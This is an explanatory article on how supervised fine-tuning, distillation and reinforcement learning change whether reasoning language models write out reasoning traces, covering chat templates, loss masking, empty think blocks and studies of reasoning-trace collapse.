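# How fine-tuning changes whether a language model reasons before it answers

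## What it means for a model to think before answering

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single digit. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Those steps form the reasoning trace, and people in the field informally call writing them "thinking". The practice began with prompts. In 2022 researchers found that the words "Let's think step by step" could improve a model's results on reasoning tasks, as *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) recounts. Developers have since trained models to write out the steps without being asked.

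Further training can also remove the habit of reasoning before answering. Companies and researchers often adapt a released reasoning model to their own field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Many of those sets contain questions and answers with no reasoning in between. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) showed that after such training, a model can stop producing reasoning traces and still give plausible answers.

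### One sum, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for 42 + 79. Chat software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and some content. The model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so a model-specific rule called the chat template converts the list into such a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the template places control tokens around the messages to mark who is speaking. Here the sequence contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, a model may continue writing the user's message.

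The model continues from there with an opening tag, then the trace, perhaps "40 and 70 make 110, 2 and 9 make 11, together 121", and then a closing tag. The tags and the text between them form the think block. The model then writes the answer, "121", and an end-of-sequence token, which stops the generation. Software splits the output at the closing tag and can store the trace and the answer in separate fields.

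The model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same procedure before the closing tag, when it produces the trace, and after it, when it produces the answer. By the time it reaches the answer, though, the trace is part of the text it is continuing, so it can use the 110 and the 11.

Models differ in where the opening tag comes from. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, generates the tag itself and can therefore leave it out. The template for Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, inserts the tag, so every response starts inside a think block, though it can still lack the closing tag.

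### How fine-tuning reaches the trace

Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction on examples that somebody has chosen. The training software runs each example through the chat template. The model then assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the example more probable. The quantity it lowers is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

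Here $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the tokens of the example, and $p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $t$ given the earlier ones. The mask $m_t$ is 0 or 1. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly where the example differs from what the model would have written.

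Loss masking sets $m_t$ to 0 for chosen tokens, which removes their terms from the sum. The tokens stay in the sequence, and the model still uses them to predict later tokens. Prompts are usually masked because the model needs to learn to write replies but not users' questions, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains. In practice, the software gives each masked position a special label, which is −100 by default in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*.

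The mask is normally 1 for every token in the assistant's turn, so the formula treats reasoning and answer tokens alike. What the model learns about thinking therefore depends on the content of that turn. In *MathShikkha*, a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, Ali and Hossain (2026) trained some models on $[z; a]$, a trace $z$ followed by an answer $a$, and others on $[a]$, the answer alone, using the same problems and masking rule for both.

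It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. In their survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also describe training a model to give the answer first and then explain it. A model trained that way replies faster, and an error in the explanation can't affect the answer. But it writes the answer, 121, before any of the steps, so it gets no help from breaking the problem down.

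Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it, so the layer uses $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, $r$ is the small dimension they share, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of roughly 16.8 million.

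Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't need a written response for the model to imitate. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, including those in the trace. Qwen3's developers used 3,995 problem-checker pairs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the largest model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

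In distillation, a teacher model writes the traces, and a student model learns from them through supervised fine-tuning. Ali and Hossain had GPT-5.4 write worked solutions in Bangla and discarded or regenerated any whose final answer was wrong. Some researchers, including the Qwen team, also use "distillation" to mean training a student to match the teacher's token probabilities.

### Three senses of "not thinking"

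People say a model is "not thinking" when its thinking mode is off, when its think block is empty or absent, or when its response contains no visible reasoning. Any of these can be true without the others.

Qwen3 is a hybrid model, meaning that one set of weights has both a thinking mode and a no-think mode. A developer turns thinking off by changing the prompt. The template writes an empty think block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model continues after it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the prompts for the two modes and found no other difference. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which the prompt supplies a finished think block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

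A model can still reason elsewhere in its output when its think block is empty or absent. In the chemistry examples that Twist and colleagues used for fine-tuning, each target response is an explanation followed by the final answer, with no tags. If a model learns to write this way, software will detect no reasoning trace, even though the model explains itself before it answers.

Someone has to read a response to find out whether it contains visible inference. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into the final answer and any readable text before it, whether or not that text is in a think block. The paper gives the example of the sum 42 + 79. A reply of "121" is answer-only. "Let me think about this. The answer should be 121" looks like thinking but contains no inference. "42 + 79 = 110 + 11 = 121" is shorter and has no think tags, but it contains a step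 of inference.

The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain only the answer. The explicit inference rate is the share in which a second language model, acting as judge, finds a deduction, computation, comparison or similar step that bears on the question. Five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average. Turning thinking off can have very little effect on explicit inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote it out in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions with thinking off.

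A model that writes only "121" may still have computed the intermediate steps, because every token passes through many layers of computation where intermediate results can form without becoming text. Lei and colleagues make no claim about this hidden computation. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-7B with sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To finish the sentence, the model needs a country that it never writes. Merin replaced the part of the internal state that encodes the country with the same part from a prompt about another country. Over 1,038 pairs of prompts, this switched the output to the other prompt's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a randomly chosen part did, which shows that the model was using the unwritten country.

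Hidden steps of this sort are not always present, and they are hard to detect. Merin also tested two-step arithmetic problems that a model answered directly. Swapping the entire internal state at the positions between the first step and the answer almost never (0.2–0.3% of pairs) produced the answer expected if the model were carrying the first result forward. In the capitals task, a simple classifier could read the country almost perfectly from the state at the last token of the prompt, but swapping the whole state there had no effect on the output, so information can be present in the network without being used. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should treat hidden states as the default object of study for reasoning. Merin's mixed results support the weaker claim that a lack of written reasoning does not settle whether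 hidden computation took place.

### Counting the traces that survive

Twist and colleagues sort outputs into four categories by structure, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model still writes out its reasoning. Reasoning is valid if the trace is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. It is empty if there is nothing between the tags, and missing if the software can't extract a trace. It is truncated if a trace begins but never properly ends, either because the output hits the length limit or because the model emits its end-of-sequence token before closing the block. The share of outputs in each category gives the valid, empty, missing and truncated reasoning rates.

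They also report accuracy computed only over outputs with valid reasoning. They leave it blank when there are ten or fewer such outputs, because one or two answers would then change it a lot.

The following figures are invented. The same 100 questions go to a model before and after fine-tuning:

| Reasoning in the output | Before: outputs (correct) | After: outputs (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90 (72) | 30 (24) |
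| Empty | 0 (0) | 50 (37) |
| Missing | 0 (0) | 15 (11) |
| Truncated | 10 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy where reasoning is valid | 80% | 80% |

Anyone tracking only overall accuracy would miss the loss of two thirds of the valid traces, because overall accuracy stays the same. It is an average of the accuracy with valid reasoning and the accuracy without it, weighted by the share of outputs in each group. In this example, the model answers well enough without a trace to make up for the traces it lost. If it had answered worse without them, overall accuracy would have dropped while the 80% in the bottom row stayed the same. Twist and colleagues treat a falling valid reasoning rate with a steady bottom row as the sign of reasoning-trace collapse, their name for the loss of complete, non-empty traces during fine-tuning.

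These measures cover only structure, so nonsense between correctly placed tags counts as valid reasoning, and a careful explanation outside the tags counts as missing. Reasoning models also don't start with perfect scores. Before any of this fine-tuning, Twist and colleagues gave 256 chemistry questions to Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model distilled from the traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It produced valid reasoning on 57.4% of them and none that the software could extract on the other 42.6%. Their percentages convert to 76 correct answers out of 147 with a trace and 7 out of 109 without one. That gap is very large, but whether a question got a trace depended on the model's own output, and the model may have left the trace out on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

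## What training on reasoning traces teaches a model

Llama-R1-8B, the model that answered those chemistry questions, learned to write reasoning traces by imitation. It is one of six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1. To make the six, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained long reasoning traces (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It used no reinforcement learning on them. Developers also use traces from a teacher model to preserve reasoning in a model that already reasons, but these Qwen and Llama models did not already have the habit of reasoning before they answered.

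### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

The team collected the traces by having a partly trained version of R1 attempt each problem several times and keeping only the responses that reached the correct answer. They also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, averaging 6,094 tokens in mathematics and 7,436 in programming. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, wrote traces for some of these, while simple messages such as "hello" got a reply with no trace.

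The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a leading non-reasoning model at the time. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%. Guo and colleagues also trained the same 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of on traces, and it solved 47.0%.

Those scores mix several influences, because the students also saw hundreds of thousands of new problems and worked solutions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, isolated the trace. They started from base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, and trained them on 20,480 maths examples written by Qwen3-32B. Each response had a think block followed by a step-by-step solution. For comparison, they deleted the think blocks and trained on the solutions alone. They also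 tried 20,000 traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy on AIME24 came out as follows:

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| Maths with traces | 66.0% | 47.7% | 16.7% |
| Same maths, traces deleted | 17.0% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7% | 26.0% | 2.3% |

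Training on examples with think blocks raised Qwen3-14B's score by 51 points, but deleting the blocks from the training data cut the gain to 2. The remaining solutions still included explanations of their steps, so the gain came from the exploratory text before them, with its false starts and checks. The think blocks also make each example much longer, so the two runs differ in the amount of text as well as its kind. Countdown traces contain exploration but hardly any mathematics, and training on them still nearly tripled the 14B model's score.

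### What the loss rewards

Because the loss treats every token in the assistant's turn alike, what the student learns depends on which tokens appear where.

Every training response that has a trace starts with the same opening tag. Training on hundreds of thousands of these examples makes that tag a more likely first token, so the student learns to open a think block by default. However, DeepSeek warned users that R1 models sometimes write an empty think block and go straight to the answer, which can hurt performance. It recommended forcing every response to start with the opening tag and a line break. DeepSeek didn't explain the behavior, but training examples without traces, such as replies to "hello", may have taught the models that they could skip the trace. According to NVIDIA's page for R1-0528, an updated version, users no longer need to force the tag.

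The student model learns from every word of the trace after the tag, including the conversational ones. Guo and colleagues wanted traces in the first person, with short paragraphs and a conversational tone. One of their training examples opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and, after reaching a formula, continues "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". A model that imitates this example learns to write the algebra and also to write "Wait" after a result.

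Some of these tokens contribute far more to the loss than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of Qwen3-8B on each token of traces from R1-0528. Before training, about 55% of tokens, including those in routine calculation, had a loss below 0.1, meaning that the model already gave them a probability above 90%. The large losses come where the reasoning changes direction, on words like "Perhaps", "Another" and "Similarly", so much of the training signal concerns these changes. The average loss on such words fell from 3.54 to 1.53 during training, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 3% to about 22%.

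Checking and backtracking appear early in fine-tuning. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on R1 traces, then used a keyword list and a judge model to find responses that reconsider earlier steps. The share of such responses rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 examples.

The model gets much less practice at closing the block. In a trace of 6,000 tokens, the closing tag is the correct next token only once, and every other position trains the model to continue. How soon a student stops therefore depends heavily on the length of its training traces. When Guo and colleagues prepared data for R1 itself, they had DeepSeek-V3 write traces of two or three sentences for trivial sums. The finished R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1.

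The training loss does not test whether a reasoning step is true, but this matters less than one might expect. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers or missing reasoning keywords in the training traces had little effect on performance, while the structure of the traces was critical. They also taught long reasoning with little data and low-rank adaptation.

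### New ability, or better timing?

If training on a small set of partly wrong examples can make a model reason before it answers, perhaps the model could already reason and the training only got it to do so. Researchers call this elicitation. The rival view is that traces teach the model operations it couldn't perform before. The Countdown result fits either view, since practice at trial and error could bring out an existing skill or build a new one.

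Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models out of base models. They used nine pairs, each with a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series) and four with distillation (DeepSeek's R1 students). The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised training on traces, then reinforcement learning.

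They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into kinds using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's internal state as a mix of a few learned features. They averaged the state over each sentence and allowed only 5 to 15 features per model, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of step. A language model then labeled each feature. The sorting was quite stable. When they retrained the autoencoder for one 7B model with different random seeds, 93.3% of the features matched on average.

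Next they looked for a way to trigger each kind of step in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and marked the positions where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. At those positions they trained one steering vector for each kind of step. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal state to change what it writes. They added each vector about 37% of the way through the base model's layers, to make the reasoning model's next token more likely. A small extra network set the strength.

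They then combined the parts into a hybrid, in which the base model generates the text. Where the two models agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's internal state selects a category, and the matching vector steers the base model. The reasoning model thus supplies the timing and the kind of step, while the base model has to carry the step out. Venhoff and colleagues scored each hybrid by how much of the accuracy gap it closed:

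$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

These are the averages for each pair over three sets of maths problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 6% |
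| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 13% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 15% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 19% | 14% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 24% |

The four models trained by reinforcement learning average about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

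The high recovery depends on using the learned vectors, choosing the right category, and steering at the right positions. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the method with random choices for the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Picking the category at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the 32B model and made the 1.5B hybrid slightly worse than its base model.

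Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. This is plausible because reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so it has to start from things the model sometimes does. Distillation trains the model to match a teacher, whose methods it may never have used.

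The 32B models give the fairest comparison because both reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended up above 95% on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B itself scored 61%. The hybrid built with the reinforcement-learning model reached 81.8%, while the one built with the distilled model reached only 66.4%. Percentages are harder to compare for the smallest models. Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B beats its base model by only 9 points on MATH500, so a hybrid can recover nearly all of that gap with a modest improvement.

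Low recovery could also mean that the method found poor vectors for the distilled models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Style could be one reason, because a distilled model has copied its teacher's vocabulary along with its reasoning. The vectors are trained to predict the distilled model's next tokens, so their limited capacity may go to phrases like "Alright, so".

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems using distillation and reinforcement learning separately. On maths questions, distillation shifted the model's internal states by 19.2 on their scale, compared with 8.5 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the ranking of logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas distillation changed many kinds of words, including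 some irrelevant to the task. Distillation altered more of the model, but either new wording or new reasoning skills could produce that result.

Recovery also rises with the size of the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the skills the teacher demonstrates. If so, the same traces could teach a 1.5B model a new skill but mostly bring out an existing one in a much larger model.

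The evidence about reinforcement learning is stronger than the evidence about distillation. If a hybrid succeeds, the base model must have been able to carry out the steps, but a failure could mean either that the base model couldn't carry them out or that the vectors didn't trigger them. The tests also cover only mathematics.

### When only the surface gets through

A student model can learn to imitate the form of long reasoning without becoming more accurate. Luo and colleagues trained nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 maths problems with R1 traces. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B had fallen to about a quarter of its original accuracy. Even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, but it passed its starting score by 16,000 examples and reached 66% at 32,000. The smallest models never regained their original accuracy. After 220,000 examples,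 Qwen2.5-0.5B had gone from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues blame accumulated errors. The models quickly learn to write long, self-questioning responses, and each added step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step had a 99% chance of being right and no mistakes were corrected, a 20-step solution would succeed 82% of the time and a 200-step solution 13% of the time.

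A test of this explanation used arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, to avoid the complications of real maths problems. After training on 8,000 reasoning traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these expressions fell 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training changed both the length of the responses and the quality of each step.

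It is also unclear why more data helped. Luo and colleagues raised the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) from 8 to 128 as the dataset grew. Going by their settings, every run had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates, so the recovery didn't come from more updates. It could have come from the greater variety of examples or from the steadier updates that larger batches produce.

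After reinforcement learning, small models that had first been fine-tuned on 8,000 traces still trailed models trained on none. Those fine-tuned on 128,000 traces ended up ahead, even the 0.5B model, which the traces alone had made worse.

Ren and colleagues found a similar dip within a single training run. They trained models for eight passes over the same 20,480 maths examples, testing them along the way. Performance on programming, science questions and instruction-following often fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's level. Responses became much longer early in training, when the models often kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, the models wrote shorter traces and were right more often.

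A short run can therefore give the wrong impression. Huan and colleagues reported that distillation on maths made their model worse at following instructions, with its score falling from 69.2% to 42.3%. Ren and colleagues also saw a decline after one pass through their data. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B scored 68.9% on the same test, compared with 64.2% before training. (The longer training did weaken its refusals of harmful requests.)

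Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME24, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%, with the same batch size and number of updates. But accuracy fell again and responses grew longer after 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

Whether a model recovers also depends on how strong it was to begin with. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on the same examples. The 14B model improved broadly, and the 4B and 8B models improved less. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. A large model can also fail to benefit. The InternLM model, with 20 billion parameters but weak initial reasoning, gained almost nothing on AIME24 from the Countdown traces. A model seems to need some relevant knowledge before it can use the methods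 of searching and checking in the traces.

### Whose reasoning the student copies

Even among correct traces, the choice of teacher makes a large difference. Li, Xi and colleagues collected solutions to about 500,000 maths problems from two reasoning models, R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used the same problems for both and kept only traces with correct answers. Then they fine-tuned four models on each set and averaged their scores over five maths tests:

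| Student | Taught by R1-0528 | Taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The R1 traces were easier to imitate but produced weaker students. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces, against about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. This is partly because routine tokens, which lower the average loss, make up a larger share of R1's traces. The losses were much closer on the words at turning points in the reasoning. A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to which traces will produce the strongest student.

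The teachers, R1 and gpt-oss, also reason differently. Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label each step in their traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% carried an existing one forward. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. After proposing an idea, R1 moved directly to another proposal 53% of the time, without working out the consequences of the first, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Qwen3-8B learned this pattern from R1's traces and sometimes returned to ideas it had already ruled out.

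To see how much of this exploration was useful, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained two of the students. Students of gpt-oss did clearly worse, while students of R1 did only slightly worse and improved on some tests. This suggests that many of R1's steps were unnecessary.

Removing the R1 traces with the most branching also helped. When Li, Xi and colleagues kept only the half of the data with the fewest steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. Keeping the other half lowered the average to 56.2%. Length alone doesn't explain the benefit, because dropping the longest fifth of the traces reduced it to 54.5%. But the best filtered set closed less than half of the gap to the gpt-oss student, so frequent branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers.

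## How training on answers alone teaches a model to skip thinking

Most companies that want to fine-tune a reasoning model have no reasoning traces to train it on. They have support tickets filed under categories, clinical notes with billing codes, and contract clauses with risk ratings. Li and Debnath (2026) point out in *Preserving the trace*, a study from the cloud company Crusoe, that the employee who filed the ticket had reasons but the job didn't require writing them down. What a model learns from such records depends first on the chat template, which has to turn an example with no reasoning into tokens.

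### One support ticket in three templates

Suppose a bank's customer writes "Where is my card?" and an employee files the message under the label card_arrival. Li and Debnath ran this example through the templates of three reasoning models. Each template marks the start of the assistant's turn and later writes the label, but they differ in what comes between:

| Model | What the template writes before the label |
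|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | An opening think tag, a blank line, a closing think tag and another blank line |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | Nothing |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | A header for the "final" channel |

Qwen's template uses the empty-block format and Gemma's uses the omitted-block format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called harmony (OpenAI, 2025), which uses channels instead of think tags. A gpt-oss model writes its reasoning in the "analysis" channel (OpenAI, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*) and its answer in the "final" channel. An example without reasoning goes straight to the final channel, so it trains the model to pick "final" where it would normally pick "analysis".

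A template can strip the reasoning traces from training data, leaving only the answers. The gpt-oss template reads reasoning from a different field than the other two do. Li and Debnath at first filled in only the more common field, so the gpt-oss template silently dropped their traces.

Long conversations carry a similar risk. Many templates remove the reasoning from earlier turns, so training on every assistant reply at once would train the model on earlier replies that contain only answers. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and fine-tunes models, splits these conversations into several training examples so that each reply can keep its reasoning when the model trains on it. Templates also change between versions of a model. Qwen 3.6 has a setting, missing from Qwen 3.5, that can add an empty think block to an earlier reply with no stored reasoning. Li and Debnath recommend printing one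 formatted example before training to see what the template does.

### What the empty block teaches

For the label automatic_top_up, Li and Debnath count nine tokens in Qwen's target that contribute to the loss. Three make up the empty block: the opening tag, the blank line and the closing tag. The other six are the second blank line, the pieces of the label and the marker that ends the turn.

Every training example teaches the model to predict that no reasoning comes next, so Li and Debnath see the loss of reasoning as the expected result of the training objective. People often call this loss "catastrophic forgetting", the general term for a model losing old abilities as it learns new things, but Li and Debnath think the term makes the process sound too passive.

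The opening tag matters least of the three because a reasoning model already gives it a high probability. In ordinary use, the template for Qwen3-4B-Thinking also inserts it, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 FP8*, a copy of the model's documentation. The model chooses whether to reason just after that tag, when it either starts a trace or closes the block. *When2Think* (2026), which trains models to decide when to reason, likewise defines not thinking as a closing tag placed directly after the opening one.

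Suppose that, just after the opening tag, a model gives a probability of 0.999 to "Okay", the first word of a trace, and 0.001 to the closing tag. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats the choice as a single token. In Qwen's format, some of the loss would fall on the blank line between the tags.) If the training example closes the block immediately, the closing tag adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats, to the loss. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 nats.

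The push that each token receives follows from how a model computes probabilities. It gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For a training example whose correct next token is $c$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_c$, and lowering it pushes the scores by

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq c$$

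The closing tag's score therefore gets an upward push of 0.999, and the score for "Okay" gets an equal downward push. A correct token already at probability 0.99 gets an upward push of 0.01, about a hundred times smaller.

The first piece of an unfamiliar label can get a strong push too, but the correct label changes from one example to the next. Li and Debnath trained on about 7,800 bank messages with 77 possible labels, so an average label was correct for about 100 messages, while the closing tag was correct for all of them. The pushes on the closing tag therefore all go in the same direction, whatever the customer asked. This part of the account is inferred from the formula, since Li and Debnath did not measure the pushes.

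Some more general evidence suggests that such tokens do damage. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied "confident conflicts", where a model is nearly certain of one token but the training example contains another. They computed the loss without tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty), and this nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities on their tests. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) likewise argues that unlikely tokens can produce large updates that weaken what a model already does well. An empty think block fits the description of a confident conflict, but Diao and colleagues didn't test whether models kept their reasoning traces.

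### Why the change can look sudden

Suppose each update to the same invented model adds $0.1(1 - p)$ to the closing tag's score, relative to the score for "Okay", where $p$ is the current probability of closing. How often the model then skips its trace depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes it favor the likelier ones more strongly.

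| Updates | Loss on closing tag | Skips trace, sampling at temperature 1 | Skips trace, sampling at temperature 0.6 | Skips trace, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | never |
| 50 | 2.2 | 12% | 3% | never |
| 75 | 0.8 | 45% | 41% | never |
| 100 | 0.4 | 70% | 80% | always |
| 150 | 0.1 | 86% | 96% | always |

The probability of closing rises smoothly, but with greedy decoding the model switches from always thinking to never thinking at around update 79, when closing becomes more likely than "Okay". A tester using greedy decoding would see no change at update 75 and a complete loss of reasoning at update 100.

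The flip can come even earlier, because a real model spreads its probability over several possible first words. If closing has a probability of 0.35, "Okay" 0.33 and "Hmm" 0.32, sampling at temperature 1 would still start a trace 65% of the time, but greedy decoding skips it every time. Different questions also start from different probabilities, so across a test set the flips would happen at different updates and the valid reasoning rate would fall gradually.

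Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their tests, which may account for some of the abruptness they saw. It can't be the only cause of sudden changes, because Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) also found one in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, where they sampled at temperature 0.6. They mixed the weights of original and fine-tuned models in different proportions, and the share of responses with reasoning typically fell quickly once the fine-tuned part passed a certain level. The invented model shows one way this could happen. During the first 50 updates, the closing tag's score closes most of the gap with its rival's, but a tester who samples sees almost no change in the responses.

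A model can also train on empty thinking blocks and still reason before it answers. Feng and colleagues trained four models this way, and three lost some or all of their reasoning on the tasks they were trained for. The fourth, Olmo 3 7B, kept reasoning in every response. Its reasoning rate dropped, to about 86% of responses, only in a trial with a much higher learning rate, which changed its weights more than ten times as much. Twist and colleagues also trained an Olmo model on empty blocks, and it left the block empty in only 1.6% of its answers to chemistry questions. Perhaps Olmo starts with a much lower probability of closing the block immediately, so training has to raise that probability more before the model stops reasoning, but neither team tested this.

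### When the training examples have no block

In the omitted-block format, no closing tag gets an upward push, because the example doesn't contain one. The first token of the label appears where the model would normally open a thought block, so by the formula, the opening marker gets a downward push equal to its own probability. If that probability is close to 1, the push is about as strong as the one in the empty-block example. The opening marker is pushed down in every training example, while the label that gets the upward push varies. This explains Gemma's loss of reasoning more fully than Li and Debnath's account, which is that Gemma never learns to open a thought block, because Gemma could already open one before this training.

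The larger Gemma 4 models have an empty thought block in their prompts when thinking is off, but Gemma's template leaves it out of training examples. A user who proposed a fix to the template on Hugging Face found that without the block, the first token of the answer had a loss of about 12.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about four in a million. With an empty block in front of the answer, the loss fell to between 2 and 3 nats. This was a quick test on a single image, so the exact numbers may not hold more widely.

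The mismatch depends on the size of the model. According to Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma*, when thinking is off, the template adds the empty thinking block for the 12B, 26B and 31B models but not for the two smallest. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* recommends adding the block to the training prompts of larger models when the data contains no thinking. Google says this gives better results but publishes no figures. Training software usually leaves prompt tokens out of the loss, so a model trained this way would learn to answer after an empty block without learning to write one.

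Another mismatch arises when the template opens a think block in ordinary use, as Olmo-3-7B's does. After omitted-block training, the model starts its response inside a block, but none of its new training examples showed how to close one. It might write an explanation and an answer as it did in training, then stop without closing the block. The software would count this as a truncated trace.

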